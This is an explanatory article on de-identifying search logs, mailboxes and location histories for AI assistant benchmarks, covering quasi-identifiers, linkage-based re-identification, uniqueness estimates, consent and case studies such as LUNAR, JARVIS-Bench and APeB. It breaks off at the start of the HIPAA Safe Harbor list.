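# De-identifying personal account histories for AI evaluation datasets, and the re-identification risk that remains

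## What an account history holds and what it means to identify someone in it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a method for scoring the answers, that developers use to compare models. Many benchmarks consist of exam questions or programming problems. A newer kind tests assistants that work inside a person's accounts. The assistant might have to find the email in which a landlord agreed to a repair, for example, or plan a trip around places the person has already visited. These benchmarks need account histories, which are the records that a person's account accumulates over time, and the most realistic ones come from real people. De-identification means removing or altering the values that identify those people before anyone else sees the records. It lowers the chance that a reader can tell whose records they are, but seldom to zero.

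### What the records contain

A search log has one entry for each query, containing the words the person typed and structured fields such as the time, rough location, language, device type and pages clicked. In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Alphabet, Google's parent company, must protect these entries before sharing them with rival search engines. Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) report in *Anonymous in Name Only* that a protected entry still contains the query text, a regional code, the language, the device type, the day and the web addresses of the results.

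A mailbox holds messages, each with a sender, recipients, a date, a subject line, a body and sometimes attachments. The body often quotes earlier messages and ends in a signature with a job title and a phone number. A location history is a series of coordinates or named places with times. Home and workplace are usually easy to identify from it, because the phone is at one overnight and at the other during the working day.

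The most obvious difference between these records and a person's single row in a survey table is length. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* for consultation in July 2026. The guidelines use "record" for everything in a dataset that relates to one known individual, however many lines it takes up. A mailbox of ten thousand messages is one record by this definition, and the more attributes a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique.

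*The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics* (El Emam, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2011) measured how quickly people become unique as their histories get longer. It used the home postcodes of 928,708 people in the Montreal area from 1996 to 2006 to estimate how many had a sequence of postcodes that nobody else in the city shared. The share was close to zero with one year of data, 17% with two years, 35% with five and about 43% with eleven, although nearly half of the population never moved. Most of the rise came early, so cutting a history from three years to two may lower the risk a good deal, while cutting it from eleven to ten hardly matters. The study used only one postcode per year, whereas a phone can log dozens of places in a week.

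An account history also contains information about people other than the account holder. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, a study of the same Google data, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) point out that searches may concern relatives, public figures or hypothetical situations. A mailbox also contains messages that other people wrote. The account holder can agree to donate the mailbox, but the correspondents usually have not agreed, and some of the people they write about do not know that the messages exist.

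An account history also contains free text, where identifiers aren't sorted into columns as they are in a survey table. In a mailbox, a birth date may appear as "thanks for coming to my fortieth on Saturday". Garfinkel, Near and colleagues (2023) warn in *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that finding identifiers in unstructured text always requires knowledge of the particular field.

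### The words for identifying and protecting

A direct identifier is a value that points to one person by itself, such as the email address in the "From" line of a message. Search logs contain them too, since people type in their own names and phone numbers. Whether a value identifies someone directly depends partly on what other information the reader has. A stranger can learn very little from a staff number, but a colleague with the personnel list can look up whose it is.

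A quasi-identifier is a fact that can identify a person when combined with other such facts that an outsider may know, but not by itself. In the EDPB's example, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person in a suit is walking a dog. In a search log, a query for a village library's opening hours fits several hundred people, and a query about restringing a harpsichord perhaps fits as many, but a history containing both may fit only one. An identifying fact can also be about something or someone else. A device number can identify the device's owner, and the fixture list of a child's football team can help to identify a parent.

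This makes it hard to say which details in a mailbox are not quasi-identifiers. Garfinkel and colleagues acknowledge that "all information is potentially identifying information", and say that the practical task is to set priorities.

De-identification is any process that removes the association between identifying data and a person, such as deleting every email address and phone number from a mailbox. The term describes the processing and does not guarantee that people can no longer be identified. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) calls it a common but incorrect belief that data become anonymous once names, addresses and phone numbers are removed. Garfinkel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that removes the names from a file of test results but leaves in the room and time of each test. Anyone with a second file of rooms, times and names can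 put the names back. Because the hospital cannot know whether such a file exists, Garfinkel and colleagues recommend avoiding the word "anonymization". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) tells organisations not to describe data as "de-identified" while people in it remain identifiable. A builder who publishes in Europe and elsewhere should therefore describe what the processing did instead of calling the data "anonymized" or "de-identified".

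Pseudonymisation replaces direct identifiers with codes or placeholders, so that one person's records stay connected. If a sister's name becomes "Person 14" in every message, an assistant can still work out that the woman who sent the invitation later cancelled the party. Benchmark tasks often depend on such connections, but an outsider collecting facts about Person 14 depends on them too. Garfinkel and colleagues note that pseudonyms frequently raise the risk of re-identification by other routes. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with pseudonyms in place of user identifiers, and journalists identified one woman from the content of her queries. Definitions of pseudonymisation also vary. According to the *De-Identification Handbook* of the healthcare standards organisation IHE, the EDPB counts altering quasi-identifiers as pseudonymisation, while American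 and international standards use the word more narrowly, for direct identifiers.

Under EU law, data are anonymous if nobody can identify a person from them by means reasonably likely to be used. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. A statement that searches for umbrellas across a whole country rise in November is anonymous. A search log is not necessarily anonymous just because it contains no names.

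### Three kinds of disclosure

Privacy researchers distinguish several kinds of privacy failure. One is identity disclosure, or re-identification, which means correctly linking a person to their record. For example, an outsider might work out that a pseudonymised mailbox belongs to a particular dentist in Leeds, and could then read the rest of the dentist's mail.

Attribute disclosure is learning something about a person from the data, whether or not anyone has found that person's record. Suppose five search histories in a dataset come from women in their thirties in one small town, and all five contain searches about fertility treatment. A neighbour who knows that a particular woman is among the five learns that she made such searches, even if the neighbour can't tell which history is hers. Sánchez and colleagues note that either kind of disclosure can occur without the other. For example,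 an outsider may find someone's record but learn only what was already common knowledge.

A mailbox often exposes someone other than the account holder. For example, if Person 14 writes that she has left her husband, any reader who can tell that she is the account holder's sister knows whom the message is about.

Membership disclosure means learning that a person is in the dataset. This reveals little if the volunteers are a broad sample, but if the builder recruited them through a support group for gamblers, it reveals that the person probably has a gambling problem.

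Some correct guesses do not count as disclosure. In an example from the EDPB, one may infer that a man called Connor likes green because green is a popular colour, but the EDPB does not regard the colour's popularity as data about Connor. Its guidelines describe a test that involves removing the person's data, processing the rest in the same way, and checking whether the inference still works. If it does, it came from the population at large; otherwise, it relied on that person's own records. The neighbour's inference about the woman in the small town relies on her records because it works only if she is one of the five.

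Authors classify these disclosures differently. d'Entremont and colleagues group attribute and membership disclosure together as inferential disclosure. Garfinkel and colleagues follow an older statistical tradition that treats inferential disclosure as its own category, for data that let someone estimate a characteristic more accurately than before. They also cite an argument that identity and attribute disclosure are only the high-confidence cases of inferential disclosure. The distinction between identity disclosure and the other kinds matters to a dataset builder because removing names is a measure against identity disclosure, and it would not have protected the five women, whose histories already had no names.

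### How linkage works

Re-identification typically happens by linkage. An outsider takes two sources that describe some of the same people, one with names and one without, and compares the few facts that appear in both. If only one person in the world fits those facts in a nameless record, and that person appears in the named source, the record is theirs.

Sweeney's named source was the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which she bought on two diskettes for twenty dollars. It contained each voter's name, address, ZIP code (the US postal code), birth date and sex. Many American states collected, and often passed on, hospital data that contained each patient's diagnosis, ZIP code, birth date and sex, but no name. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and 365 birthdays in each of a hundred years make 365,000 possible combinations, and Cambridge had only 54,805 voters. Most combinations therefore belonged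 to no voter, and many of the rest belonged to only one, which made it easier for an attacker to match a patient to a name. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's own project, her earliest example was the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

A record can be unique in a released file even though several people outside the file would fit it equally well, so a match may be wrong. El Emam and colleagues therefore insist on measuring risk by uniqueness in the population, not in the sample. Some statisticians and companies go further and argue that, because released data are always incomplete, nobody can be sure of a match and everyone in the file can plausibly deny it. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, responded with a model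 that estimates how likely a given match is to be correct. For Weld, it gave a 58% chance that he was unique on ZIP code, birth date and sex, and a 77% chance that the match was correct. The second number is higher because a guess between two or three candidates is sometimes right. Had the record also shown that Weld had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%. The objection therefore has some force when an outsider knows three facts about a person, but much less when they know a fourth.

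Sweeney also estimated from 1990 census data that ZIP code, birth date and sex were likely to single out 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%, as they had Weld. The share fell to 53% when she used the town instead of the ZIP code, and to 18% when she used the county.

Sweeney's well-known 87% figure is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle did not have enough detail about Sweeney's method to explain the gap, but suspected the 1990 data was the cause. The full count could not be searched by ZIP code, and the smaller sample that could be searched that way grouped ages into five-year bands.

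Golle's method starts with the census count, n, of people of one sex and one year of birth in a ZIP code. If births fall evenly over the year, the chance that none of the other n − 1 people shares a given person's birthday is (364/365)^(n − 1). For Americans under fifty, the median group had about 200 people, so the chance is 58%. Much of the risk comes from the exact date of birth. In the same tables, only 4.2% of people were unique when it was replaced with the month and year, and 0.2% with the year alone.

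Later figures for other places and variables show how much the share of people who are unique depends on the detail of the data, though they don't correct Sweeney's figure. El Emam and colleagues found that about 98% of Montrealers are unique on full postcode, birth date and sex. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), 44% of Americans are unique on sex and age in years within their census block, the smallest area for which the census publishes figures. For the original three variables, Golle's 63% is safer to quote because others can reproduce it, and it is still large enough to support Sweeney's argument.

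These percentages don't measure how often attacks succeed, because an attacker also needs a named source that contains the same facts. For an account history, that source can be a register, but it can also be a professional profile, a race result, a local newspaper, or the memory of a colleague or former spouse. The matching facts can be anything the account holder once typed.

### The order of work

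A dataset builder first chooses whose records to use, or whether to invent them, and decides how much risk is acceptable. Garfinkel and colleagues put this threshold first in their thirteen steps. The builder then lists the direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers, and considers what an outsider might know and how much accuracy the tasks need. After that, the builder generalises the structured fields and masks the free text. The builder tests the result against the threshold and, if the data fail, alters them further and tests again. The builder can decide what to claim about the data and who may have them only after this testing.

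## Choosing between real, partly invented and wholly invented records

A builder who needs account histories can invent them, model invented ones on real people, mix real and invented records, or alter real ones. This choice often protects privacy more than later steps do, because nobody has to find and remove a detail that never entered the dataset. It also limits what the benchmark can measure, because invented records tend to lack the gaps, contradictions and odd habits found in real ones.

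Recent benchmarks cover all four options. *PersonaBench* (Salesforce AI Research, 2025) contains only invented people. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses generated app records modelled on those of real users, and *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) uses new emails written around the staff of a real company. *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes JARVIS-Bench, which takes the mixed option by filling the gaps in volunteers' diaries with invented events. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the logs of a video and shopping platform.

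| Benchmark | Real people behind it | Removed or altered | Still real |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PersonaBench* | None | Nothing to remove | Nothing |
| *LUNAR* | 150 users of a service platform | All original records; names and phone numbers | Patterns in the time, place and type of activity |
| *EmailBench* | Employees of Enron | All original emails | Names, email addresses, roles |
| JARVIS-Bench | 42 volunteers | Dates, surnames, precise locations | About 220 diary entries each, word for word |
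| *APeB* | 5,648 users of a shopping platform | Account identifiers, exact times, brand names, device and location data | About 187 interactions each |

### Inventing everyone

Salesforce researchers tested whether an assistant could work out a user's biography, preferences and social connections from conversations and app records. No public dataset existed for this because such data are so sensitive, so they generated profiles of invented people and then private documents to match. They tested systems that searched the documents for relevant passages and answered from those, and *PersonaBench* reports that these systems struggled.

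*P-ContextBench* (2026) uses a longer procedure. Its personas reflect the structure of a population, and the builders give each one a life story, a social circle and logs from several apps before writing the test questions. Because the builders already know the hidden facts, they can check that the logs contain enough evidence to answer each question. With real records, they would have to ask the account holder for those facts or guess them.

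Wholly invented records have a clear privacy advantage because there are no participants, and the friends, relatives and colleagues are invented too. A persona may happen to share a name and a job with somebody, but the records did not come from that person. The disadvantage is that invented records are less realistic, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues consider a serious problem. They argue that an invented user can be coherent and still lack the irregularity of a real one. Their own benchmark uses real participants, so they have an interest in this argument, but the LUNAR team measured part of the loss in realism.

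### Modelling invented records on real ones

LUNAR contains twelve weeks of app activity for each of 150 users, 143,008 records in all. For each user, a language model expanded a real demographic record into a profile of interests and habits. It then planned the weeks, the days and the time slots within each day, using the real user's spending totals, active hours and sequence of events as a guide, so that a morning metro ride would lead to a commute. Finally, the model wrote the records for each slot with the real records from the same hours in its prompt. The builders then deleted the real records and replaced names and phone numbers in the profiles with tokens.

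To see what the real material contributed, Zhang, Tong and colleagues generated a second version without it and compared both versions with a separate group of real users. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For distributions P and Q with the midpoint M = ½(P + Q), it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the second distribution predicts data drawn from the first.

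For amounts of money, the divergence was 0.330 without real material and 0.105 with it, against 0.037 between two groups of real users. For the times of people's activities, it was 0.078 without and 0.060 with, and the two real groups also differed by 0.060. The confidence intervals for the amounts do not overlap, while those for the times largely do. Without real material, a language model can apparently reproduce when people commute and eat fairly well, but what they pay much less well. A builder whose tasks don't involve spending may therefore gain little from real records. Because the experiment removed all the real material at once, it doesn't show whether general statistics on household spending would have done nearly as well as individual users' logs.

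Invented records can retain patterns from the real ones even after the real ones are deleted, because the generator aligned invented events with real ones in time, category and location. If a user travelled to the same clinic three mornings a week, the invented history may well contain similar trips, and a colleague who knew about the real ones might recognise the pattern. Zhang, Tong and colleagues state that the release contains no raw records, but this does not rule out that kind of recognition. Their quality checks cover internal plausibility, human ratings and closeness to real behaviour in general, but do not measure whether an invented history is suspiciously close to that of the person it was based on. The paper's privacy score rates whether an assistant's answers would make a user uncomfortable, not how well the 150 users are protected.

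Singh and colleagues used less real behaviour in EmailBench but more identifying information. They based it on the Enron corpus, about half a million messages from some 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A US regulator published the messages while investigating the company, and email researchers have relied on them for two decades because very few other real corporate mailboxes are public. Singh and colleagues took business themes and working relationships from the corpus and generated 65 new messages, along with linked calendar events, contacts and to-do items. The benchmark contains real people's names, email addresses, roles and affiliations, but none of the original emails.

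The invented messages disclose nothing that the named people wrote, but a reader could mistake one for a real message. Singh and colleagues warn against this and say that nobody should equate synthetic content with anonymised data. They add that the public availability of the Enron emails does not establish a right to reuse every item in them. Invented names would have avoided most of this and hardly affected the tasks, which depend on who works with whom and not on people's real names. The mailbox is also very small, and Singh and colleagues concede that searching its 65 messages is less demanding than searching a working mailbox.

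### Mixing volunteers' diaries with invented events

For JARVIS-Bench, 70 people agreed to take part in a study approved by the University of Illinois Chicago's ethics board. They logged their meals, work, travel, shopping, sleep and moods in a phone app. The researchers kept the records of 42 people, who had each logged for 28 to 44 days. They excluded the other 28 because fourteen had logged too little, six had not finished a survey, and eight did not confirm that the finished history resembled their lives.

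Each history has about 440 events, half recorded by the participant and half invented to fill the gaps. All the correct answers come from the participants, who recorded what they preferred, how they felt and when they would have liked help. But the real entries alone were too sparse for a good test. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues removed the invented events, the accuracy of four models fell by 2 to 11 percentage points. Three of those models had been up to 4.4 points apart but were now within 0.6 points of each other, which made the benchmark much less useful for comparing them.

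The researchers replaced calendar dates with relative days, so an entry might be marked "Day 12, 23:40". They also removed surnames and precise locations. The real entries are otherwise unchanged and keep any clock times, including when the participant woke, left home and came back. The invented events have only rough time labels such as "dusk". An automatic filter rejects dates, weekday names and real names in the invented text. For the real entries, the same program checks that the wording matches the original exactly, although identifying details are most likely to appear in the real half.

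Zhang, Huang and colleagues call their collection protocol "fully anonymous", but anyone who knows that a friend took part has only 42 histories to search. Each comes with a gender, an age band, a region, an occupation and a self-description, and remembering a single evening with the friend might be enough to pick the right one. Participants also had to confirm that the finished history felt like a plausible stretch of their own life. This is good evidence of realism, but a flatmate may recognise the history too. The paper reports no attempt to identify the participants, so nobody knows how hard it would be.

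Other benchmarks use real people's records. Zhang, Huang and colleagues compare theirs with 26 others and class 13 of them as real, though some of these contain only short or scripted sessions. The larger ones tend to cover one kind of activity. For example, MemoryCD uses Amazon reviews, and Zhang, Tong and colleagues list PersonalWAB, which uses browsing activity. Lifelog collections cover more of a person's life, with photographs, sensor readings and sometimes emails, but they often come from one person or a small group. If a collection has only one contributor, anyone who identifies that person knows whose records they all are.

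### Using altered platform logs

APeB uses data from a platform where people watch short videos and livestreams and buy the products they see. Each of the 5,648 cases is one user's shopping session. It contains at least two searches, the first often vague (such as "campus ootd", meaning an outfit for university), and at least ten views of products or media. It ends with a purchase within half an hour. A model receives a search, the user's earlier history and the products the user looked at, and has to rank the purchased product first.

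The most useful part of the real logs is that list of products. GPT-5.2 ranked the purchased item first 95.9% of the time when the alternatives were random products from the whole dataset, but only 25.6% of the time when they were products the user had actually considered. Someone inventing a shopper would have to guess which products that person had considered but not bought. The purchase is still an imperfect measure of taste, since it also depends on what the platform displayed prominently and had in stock.

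Yang and colleagues plan to release the data after a privacy and compliance review. They will replace account identifiers with codes, make times and prices less precise, and leave out device, location and profile data. They will also replace brand and product names with substitutes that stay consistent within each case, so a model can still detect repeat purchases of the same brand.

They name re-identification through rare behaviour patterns as one of the main risks. Yet the checks they describe look for phone numbers, usernames, exact timestamps and similar identifiers, and a rare pattern can consist entirely of ordinary purchases. For example, such a check would not flag purchases of goat feed, insulin cooling bags and left-handed scissors, even though the combination could identify the buyer. Finding these patterns requires comparing users or having someone try to identify them.

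### Keeping only what the tasks need

A builder who uses real records can keep fewer of them. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what the purpose requires. In APeB, Yang and colleagues keep only interactions from the 60 days before the search, discard views shorter than ten seconds and cap the number of interactions. This leaves an average of 187 interactions per user, 82 with products and 105 with videos or livestreams. They report that this is about a tenth of a user's shopping-related activity.

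Yang and colleagues found that longer user histories did not help two models pick the right product. In a test on 500 cases, DeepSeek-R1 ranked the right product first 24.2% of the time with 60 past interactions and 23.8% with 240, while Qwen3-235B scored 22.7% and 21.9%. It did matter whose history the models saw, because shuffling the histories between users lowered the scores to 21.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.5% for Qwen3-235B.

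The results from JARVIS-Bench are similar. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of 54 models on this task, correctly answered 35.0% of the questions about a participant's preferences with no history, 51.2% with the first 14 days and 55.0% with the whole period. The kind of record also matters. Entries about waking, sleeping and napping belong to the largest category, which contains nearly a quarter of all events. Without them, three versions of GPT-5 lost less than one point on average on questions about daily routine. Without the entertainment entries, they lost 12.8 points on questions about leisure. The researchers could have left out the wake and bed times, which are among the most precise facts in the data, with almost no loss of accuracy on this task.

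A mailbox is harder to cut down because testing search requires many irrelevant messages. The builder can invent those and keep real messages only where a task depends on them.

Minimisation also lowers the re-identification risk by less than the reduction to a tenth suggests. An outsider with 187 interactions, including 18 past orders on average, can match on far more than the ZIP code, birth date and sex that single out most Americans. If uniqueness rises fastest early in a history, as it did in Montreal, halving a 60-day history may limit what an intruder learns about a person more than it lowers the chance of the intruder finding them.

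### Consent and the people who did not give it

The volunteers in JARVIS-Bench agreed to take part in a study, kept a diary for it and saw their own finished histories before release. For APeB, Yang and colleagues rely on the platform's privacy policy and its contractual terms on data use. Users who accepted these to watch videos probably did not consider that their data might be used in a benchmark.

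Neither kind of agreement covers the other people in the records, such as a brother who wrote to the donor about his debts or a colleague whose illness she discussed with a manager. Under the GDPR, information about them is their personal data, and the builder needs a legal basis other than the donor's consent to use it. Asking them all for consent is seldom practical, since years of email can involve hundreds of correspondents. Asking would also reveal to each of them that the donor is in the dataset.

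Collecting less about other people in the first place is more practical. A diary contains only what the participant chose to write about them, whereas a mailbox contains messages they wrote themselves. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also considered the people in participants' photographs. In the text of each history, they replaced pictures with captions, and they instructed the captioning model not to identify anyone by name or appearance and not to copy private text. However, two of the tasks can also show the tested model the photograph itself, and the privacy measures they list concern only the captions.

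For a mailbox, a builder could keep the messages that the donor wrote, delete the quoted text below them and invent the other side of each conversation. This makes the mailbox somewhat less realistic, because invented replies may be more helpful and punctual than real ones. The donor's messages also still describe other people, and the builder must mask those passages or leave them out.

### The trade in work archives

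Consent is an even larger problem in the market for old company data. Forbes reported that US firms that help failed companies close down now sell those companies' internal communications to AI developers. Developers use the material to build simulated workplaces where AI agents train on realistic office work, according to Gizmodo. Heise online's *Lucrative internal data* reports that a buyer typically pays between $10,000 and $100,000 for Slack chats, emails, source code and other files. SimpleClosure, one of the firms selling this data, has processed nearly 100 such deals in a year and recovered over $1 million for the founders, according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*. If the total is not much above $1 million, the average archive sold for a price near the bottom of that range.

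When the transcription company cielo24 closed, its chief executive sold thirteen years of Slack messages, project tickets and staff emails through SimpleClosure, according to the Forbes text in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. In such a sale, the head of the company decides whether to sell messages written by former employees, who may have written about customers, job applicants and one another.

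Futurism describes SimpleClosure as "supposedly anonymizing" the archives before a buyer gets them. A benchmark builder considering buying one needs to know what the seller removed and who checked the result. Office chat is especially hard to de-identify because former colleagues can recognise an author from details of projects, holidays and quarrels that would mean nothing to a stranger.

Some sellers ask the individual. Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) describes a marketplace whose users install a tracker on their phone, switch off any category they want to keep private, such as searches, and set their own price. They can also refuse to sell to particular companies. This is much closer to informed consent than the sale of a defunct company's archive. But users can charge more if they share more, which works against data minimisation, and the friends who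 appear in their social media activity have no say.

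## Listing the direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers

After choosing whose records to use, the builder has to list everything in them that could identify a person. All later steps depend on this list. If the builder overlooks the choir rehearsals in a participant's calendar, nobody will generalise or mask them, and the people who test the de-identified records may not think to look for them either.

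For structured fields, the builder can open a full export of the account and list every field, including any the app never displays. Free text takes longer because someone has to read it. The builder can read a sample of each participant's messages and searches, note every fact about the participant or the people around them, and then search the rest of the history for the same facts in other words. Each entry should record where the value occurs, whom it concerns, who outside the project might know it, and whether any benchmark task needs it. Participants can help, since they know which details their friends would recognise.

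| History | Direct identifiers | Quasi-identifiers | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | Account, device and advertising IDs; IP addresses; the person's own name, email address or phone number typed as a query; a home address used as the start of a route | Local shops, schools and clubs; professional jargon; a language rare in the region; phone model; usual hours of use | Symptoms, debts, legal trouble, religion, politics, sexuality |
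| Email | Names and addresses in headers, signatures and quoted replies; phone numbers; customer numbers and booking codes; file names that contain a person's name; links that open an account | Employer and job title; recurring correspondents; mailing lists; dates of events; time zone and mail software; writing style | Test results, salaries, quarrels, passwords, other people's confidences |
| Locations | Device IDs; coordinates of the home; saved places labelled with a name | Workplace; children's school; regular routes and times; single trips, such as to a wedding or a conference | Visits to clinics, places of worship, political meetings or shelters; nights at someone else's home |

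A home address belongs with the direct identifiers even when several people share it, because someone can often find a resident's name in a property register or on the doorbell. Even a short series of places and times can be unique to one person, so the dataset builder should list the sequence of visits as well as each place.

The last column lists what an outsider would learn, and a value can belong both there and in another column. For example, a rare illness is sensitive and also a quasi-identifier for any colleague who knows about it. A password is a special case because it can do harm even if nobody works out whose it is.

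The US health department, HHS, describes three properties that help rank the entries. Replicability is how consistently a fact holds for the person, availability is whether it also appears in a source that names people, and distinguishability is how much it sets the person apart. A birth date ranks high on all three. A blood glucose reading may be unique in a dataset, but it changes from test to test and rarely appears next to a name outside healthcare. In a mailbox, choir membership ranks much higher than the total of a restaurant bill, which only the people at the table could know.

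Outsiders can find out more of what is in an account history than of what is in a hospital file. When d'Entremont and colleagues compiled profiles of strangers from public sources, they could collect job titles, employment histories, education, languages, skills, hometowns, hobbies and conference travel. All of these belong in the inventory. The EDPB also counts partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among those who may be able to identify someone, and they know many things that aren't on any website.

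A language model can speed up the reading, but it will miss some personal details. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, gave three small OpenAI models 50 invented posts in which people had already marked every personal disclosure. GPT-5-mini found the most, 79% on average, but about a third of what it listed was wrong. Larger models may well do better, but a builder who relies on one should measure how much it misses on a sample that a person has read. Detectors made for names and contact details are not a substitute. Li and colleagues also collected 166 real chatbot queries in which people disclosed something about themselves, and such a detector found nothing in some of them.

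### Items that are easy to miss

Mail programs hide most of an email's header. Besides the sender and recipients, the header can list the servers that handled the message, the sender's IP address, time zone and mail software, and the name of a mailing list. The EDPB notes that websites can recognise a visitor from the combination of browser, operating system, screen resolution and time zone. The technical details in a header can be combined to recognise a sender in a similar, though less precise, way.

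A builder who deletes the signature from every message may still leave dozens of copies in the quoted replies further down the same threads. Attachment filenames can include a person's name, as in "Contract_H_Lindqvist_signed.pdf", and the document's properties may contain its author's name even if the builder renames the file. Photographs may contain the coordinates of where they were taken.

On many airline websites, a booking code and a surname are enough to open the reservation, although the code looks like a harmless string of random letters and digits. Links to password resets, shared documents and online invoices often contain a long random token, and anyone who has the link can open the page while the token is valid. According to d'Entremont and colleagues, the European Commission mentions private links alongside passwords and social security numbers as likely unique identifiers.

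In search histories, the builder should look for people searching for themselves and for requests for directions that repeatedly start from the same address. Sánchez and colleagues found both in Google's protected search records, along with email addresses and phone numbers that went undetected because people had typed them in unusual ways. An inventory therefore needs to list the forms each identifier can take, such as phone numbers written in groups of three digits or email addresses with the "at" spelled out.

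Some identifying patterns are spread across many records. Even if a builder replaces every correspondent's name with a code, a relative may recognise the circle because one person writes every Sunday evening, another writes only when the rent is due, and four others always appear together. Writing style is also spread across the mailbox, in dialect words, habitual misspellings and ways of signing off. The EDPB gives "the one with the northern accent" as an example of a description that can identify someone, and a written dialect can do the same. These patterns are hard to remove, but a builder who has listed them can at least avoid claiming that only the names were identifying.

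### How context changes the class of a value

"Head teacher" is a quasi-identifier in a large city, where it fits hundreds of people. In a village with one school it identifies a single person, so the builder should treat it as a direct identifier. Most occupations could stay in a patient's record, but HHS gives the example of "current President of State University", which identifies the patient.

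How much a language identifies someone also depends on where they live. A search in Finnish reveals almost nothing about a person in Finland, but in a rural Irish county it may narrow the candidates to one household. Dates can change class too. "The day of the storm" is vague in a national dataset, but anyone who knows which town the writer lives in can work out the exact date.

The cost of a source that lists people by name also affects the risk of re-identification. According to HHS, a voter register was free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same birth date was easier to exploit in North Carolina. However, prices change, and a neighbour can identify someone without a register.

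How participants were recruited is also part of the context. If all the volunteers work at one animal hospital, and the builder mentions this in a paper, an outsider can search only the hospital's staff instead of the whole town. Being a vet then no longer distinguishes participants, but being the only vet who sings in a choir may be enough to identify someone. The inventory should therefore contain entries such as "job title, in a town of 60,000, participants recruited through local clubs", not just "job title". If the builder later adds participants from a village, someone has to review the old entries.

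### Counting the people who fit

Ordinary facts can identify a person when combined. Nora, an invented participant, is between 40 and 44, works as a veterinary specialist and sings in a choir in a town of 60,000 people. She has donated her searches, emails and location history. The dataset builder has removed her name, but her searches concern heart valves in dogs, her emails mention Thursday rehearsals, and her phone's location reveals the town.

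Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, estimate how many people fit such a description with the formula

k = n × p,

where n is the size of the population and p is the share of it that has all the traits. Suppose half of the town's residents are women, one in 14 is aged 40 to 44, one in 1,000 is a veterinary specialist and one in 100 sings in a choir. If these traits are independent of one another, p is the product of the four shares:

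k = 60,000 × 1/2 × 1/14 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 ≈ 0.02.

This is an expected number, so fifty such towns would together have about one person like Nora on average. Given that Nora lives in this town, the chance that a second person there fits is only about 2%, so she is almost certainly the only one. In a city of six million with the same shares, the formula would give about two people.

The four traits do not contribute equally. Zheng and colleagues measure privacy on a logarithmic scale, where halving the group removes one bit. Singling out one person among 60,000 takes 15.9 bits. Nora's sex supplies 1.0, her age band 3.8, the choir 6.6 and her occupation 10.0, for a total of 21.4. Deleting her age band would still leave 17.6 bits, more than enough to single her out. To protect her, a builder should start with her occupation, which alone narrows the town to about 60 people.

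The calculation assumes the traits are independent, and they rarely are. In Nora's town, two thirds of the 60 veterinary specialists might be women, which leaves 40. Specialists are all of working age, so perhaps one in eight of these women is between 40 and 44, which leaves five. If one in 50 of them sings in a choir, the expected number who fit all the traits is 0.1, about five times the first estimate. The chance that someone else fits is about 10%, so Nora is still probably unique. But if the animal hospital has its own choir and half the staff belong to it, two or three women would fit, and an outsider could not tell from these facts which one is Nora.

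This second calculation uses conditional shares, meaning the share of people with a trait among those who have the previous ones. Zheng and colleagues built a method called BRANCH that has a language model do the same. The model first puts the traits in an order for which statistics are likely to exist. For example, the share of women among technology workers is easier to find than the share of technology workers among women. The model then decides which traits depend on which and estimates each share separately. Models that only reasoned step by step often multiplied the shares of dependent traits as if the traits were independent. One model did this with autism and social anxiety, although social anxiety is much more common among autistic people.

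Li and colleagues, who use a simplified version of BRANCH, note that assuming independence often makes the estimate too low. They accept this because it errs on the side of caution, but it does so only when the traits tend to occur together. Suppose another participant is 42 and retired. If a fifth of the town is retired, multiplying the shares gives about 860 retired people aged 40 to 44, while the true number may be a dozen. When traits rarely occur together, assuming independence makes a person look much safer from re-identification than they are.

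Zheng and colleagues also had annotators estimate by hand the sizes of 100 groups whose true sizes were available from census and university records. The annotators were off by 22% on average. BRANCH is much less precise, coming within a factor of five of the annotators' figure for about 73% of the texts. An error of that size hardly matters for Nora, whose expected number would stay below one. But a participant with an estimate of four could be unique, or 20 people could fit her description, so a builder should not rely on the model's number there.

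When Li and colleagues' estimator has too little information, it defaults to a population of 400 million. A message full of unusual traits can therefore appear as safe as an empty one if no statistics exist for those traits. The builder should record traits without statistics as "rarity unknown" and assume that they are rare.

As with the census percentages, Nora's uniqueness does not mean that anyone could find her. A fellow singer would know all four facts, but a stranger might have to compare a register of veterinary specialists with the choir's concert programmes.

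### What a fixed list leaves in a mailbox

Instead of making an open-ended inventory, a builder could work through a fixed list. The best-known one belongs to HIPAA, the US health privacy law. HIPAA seldom applies to a benchmark builder, but anyone can borrow the list as a checklist. Its "Safe Harbor" method, set out in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, covers 18 types of identifier:

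1. Names
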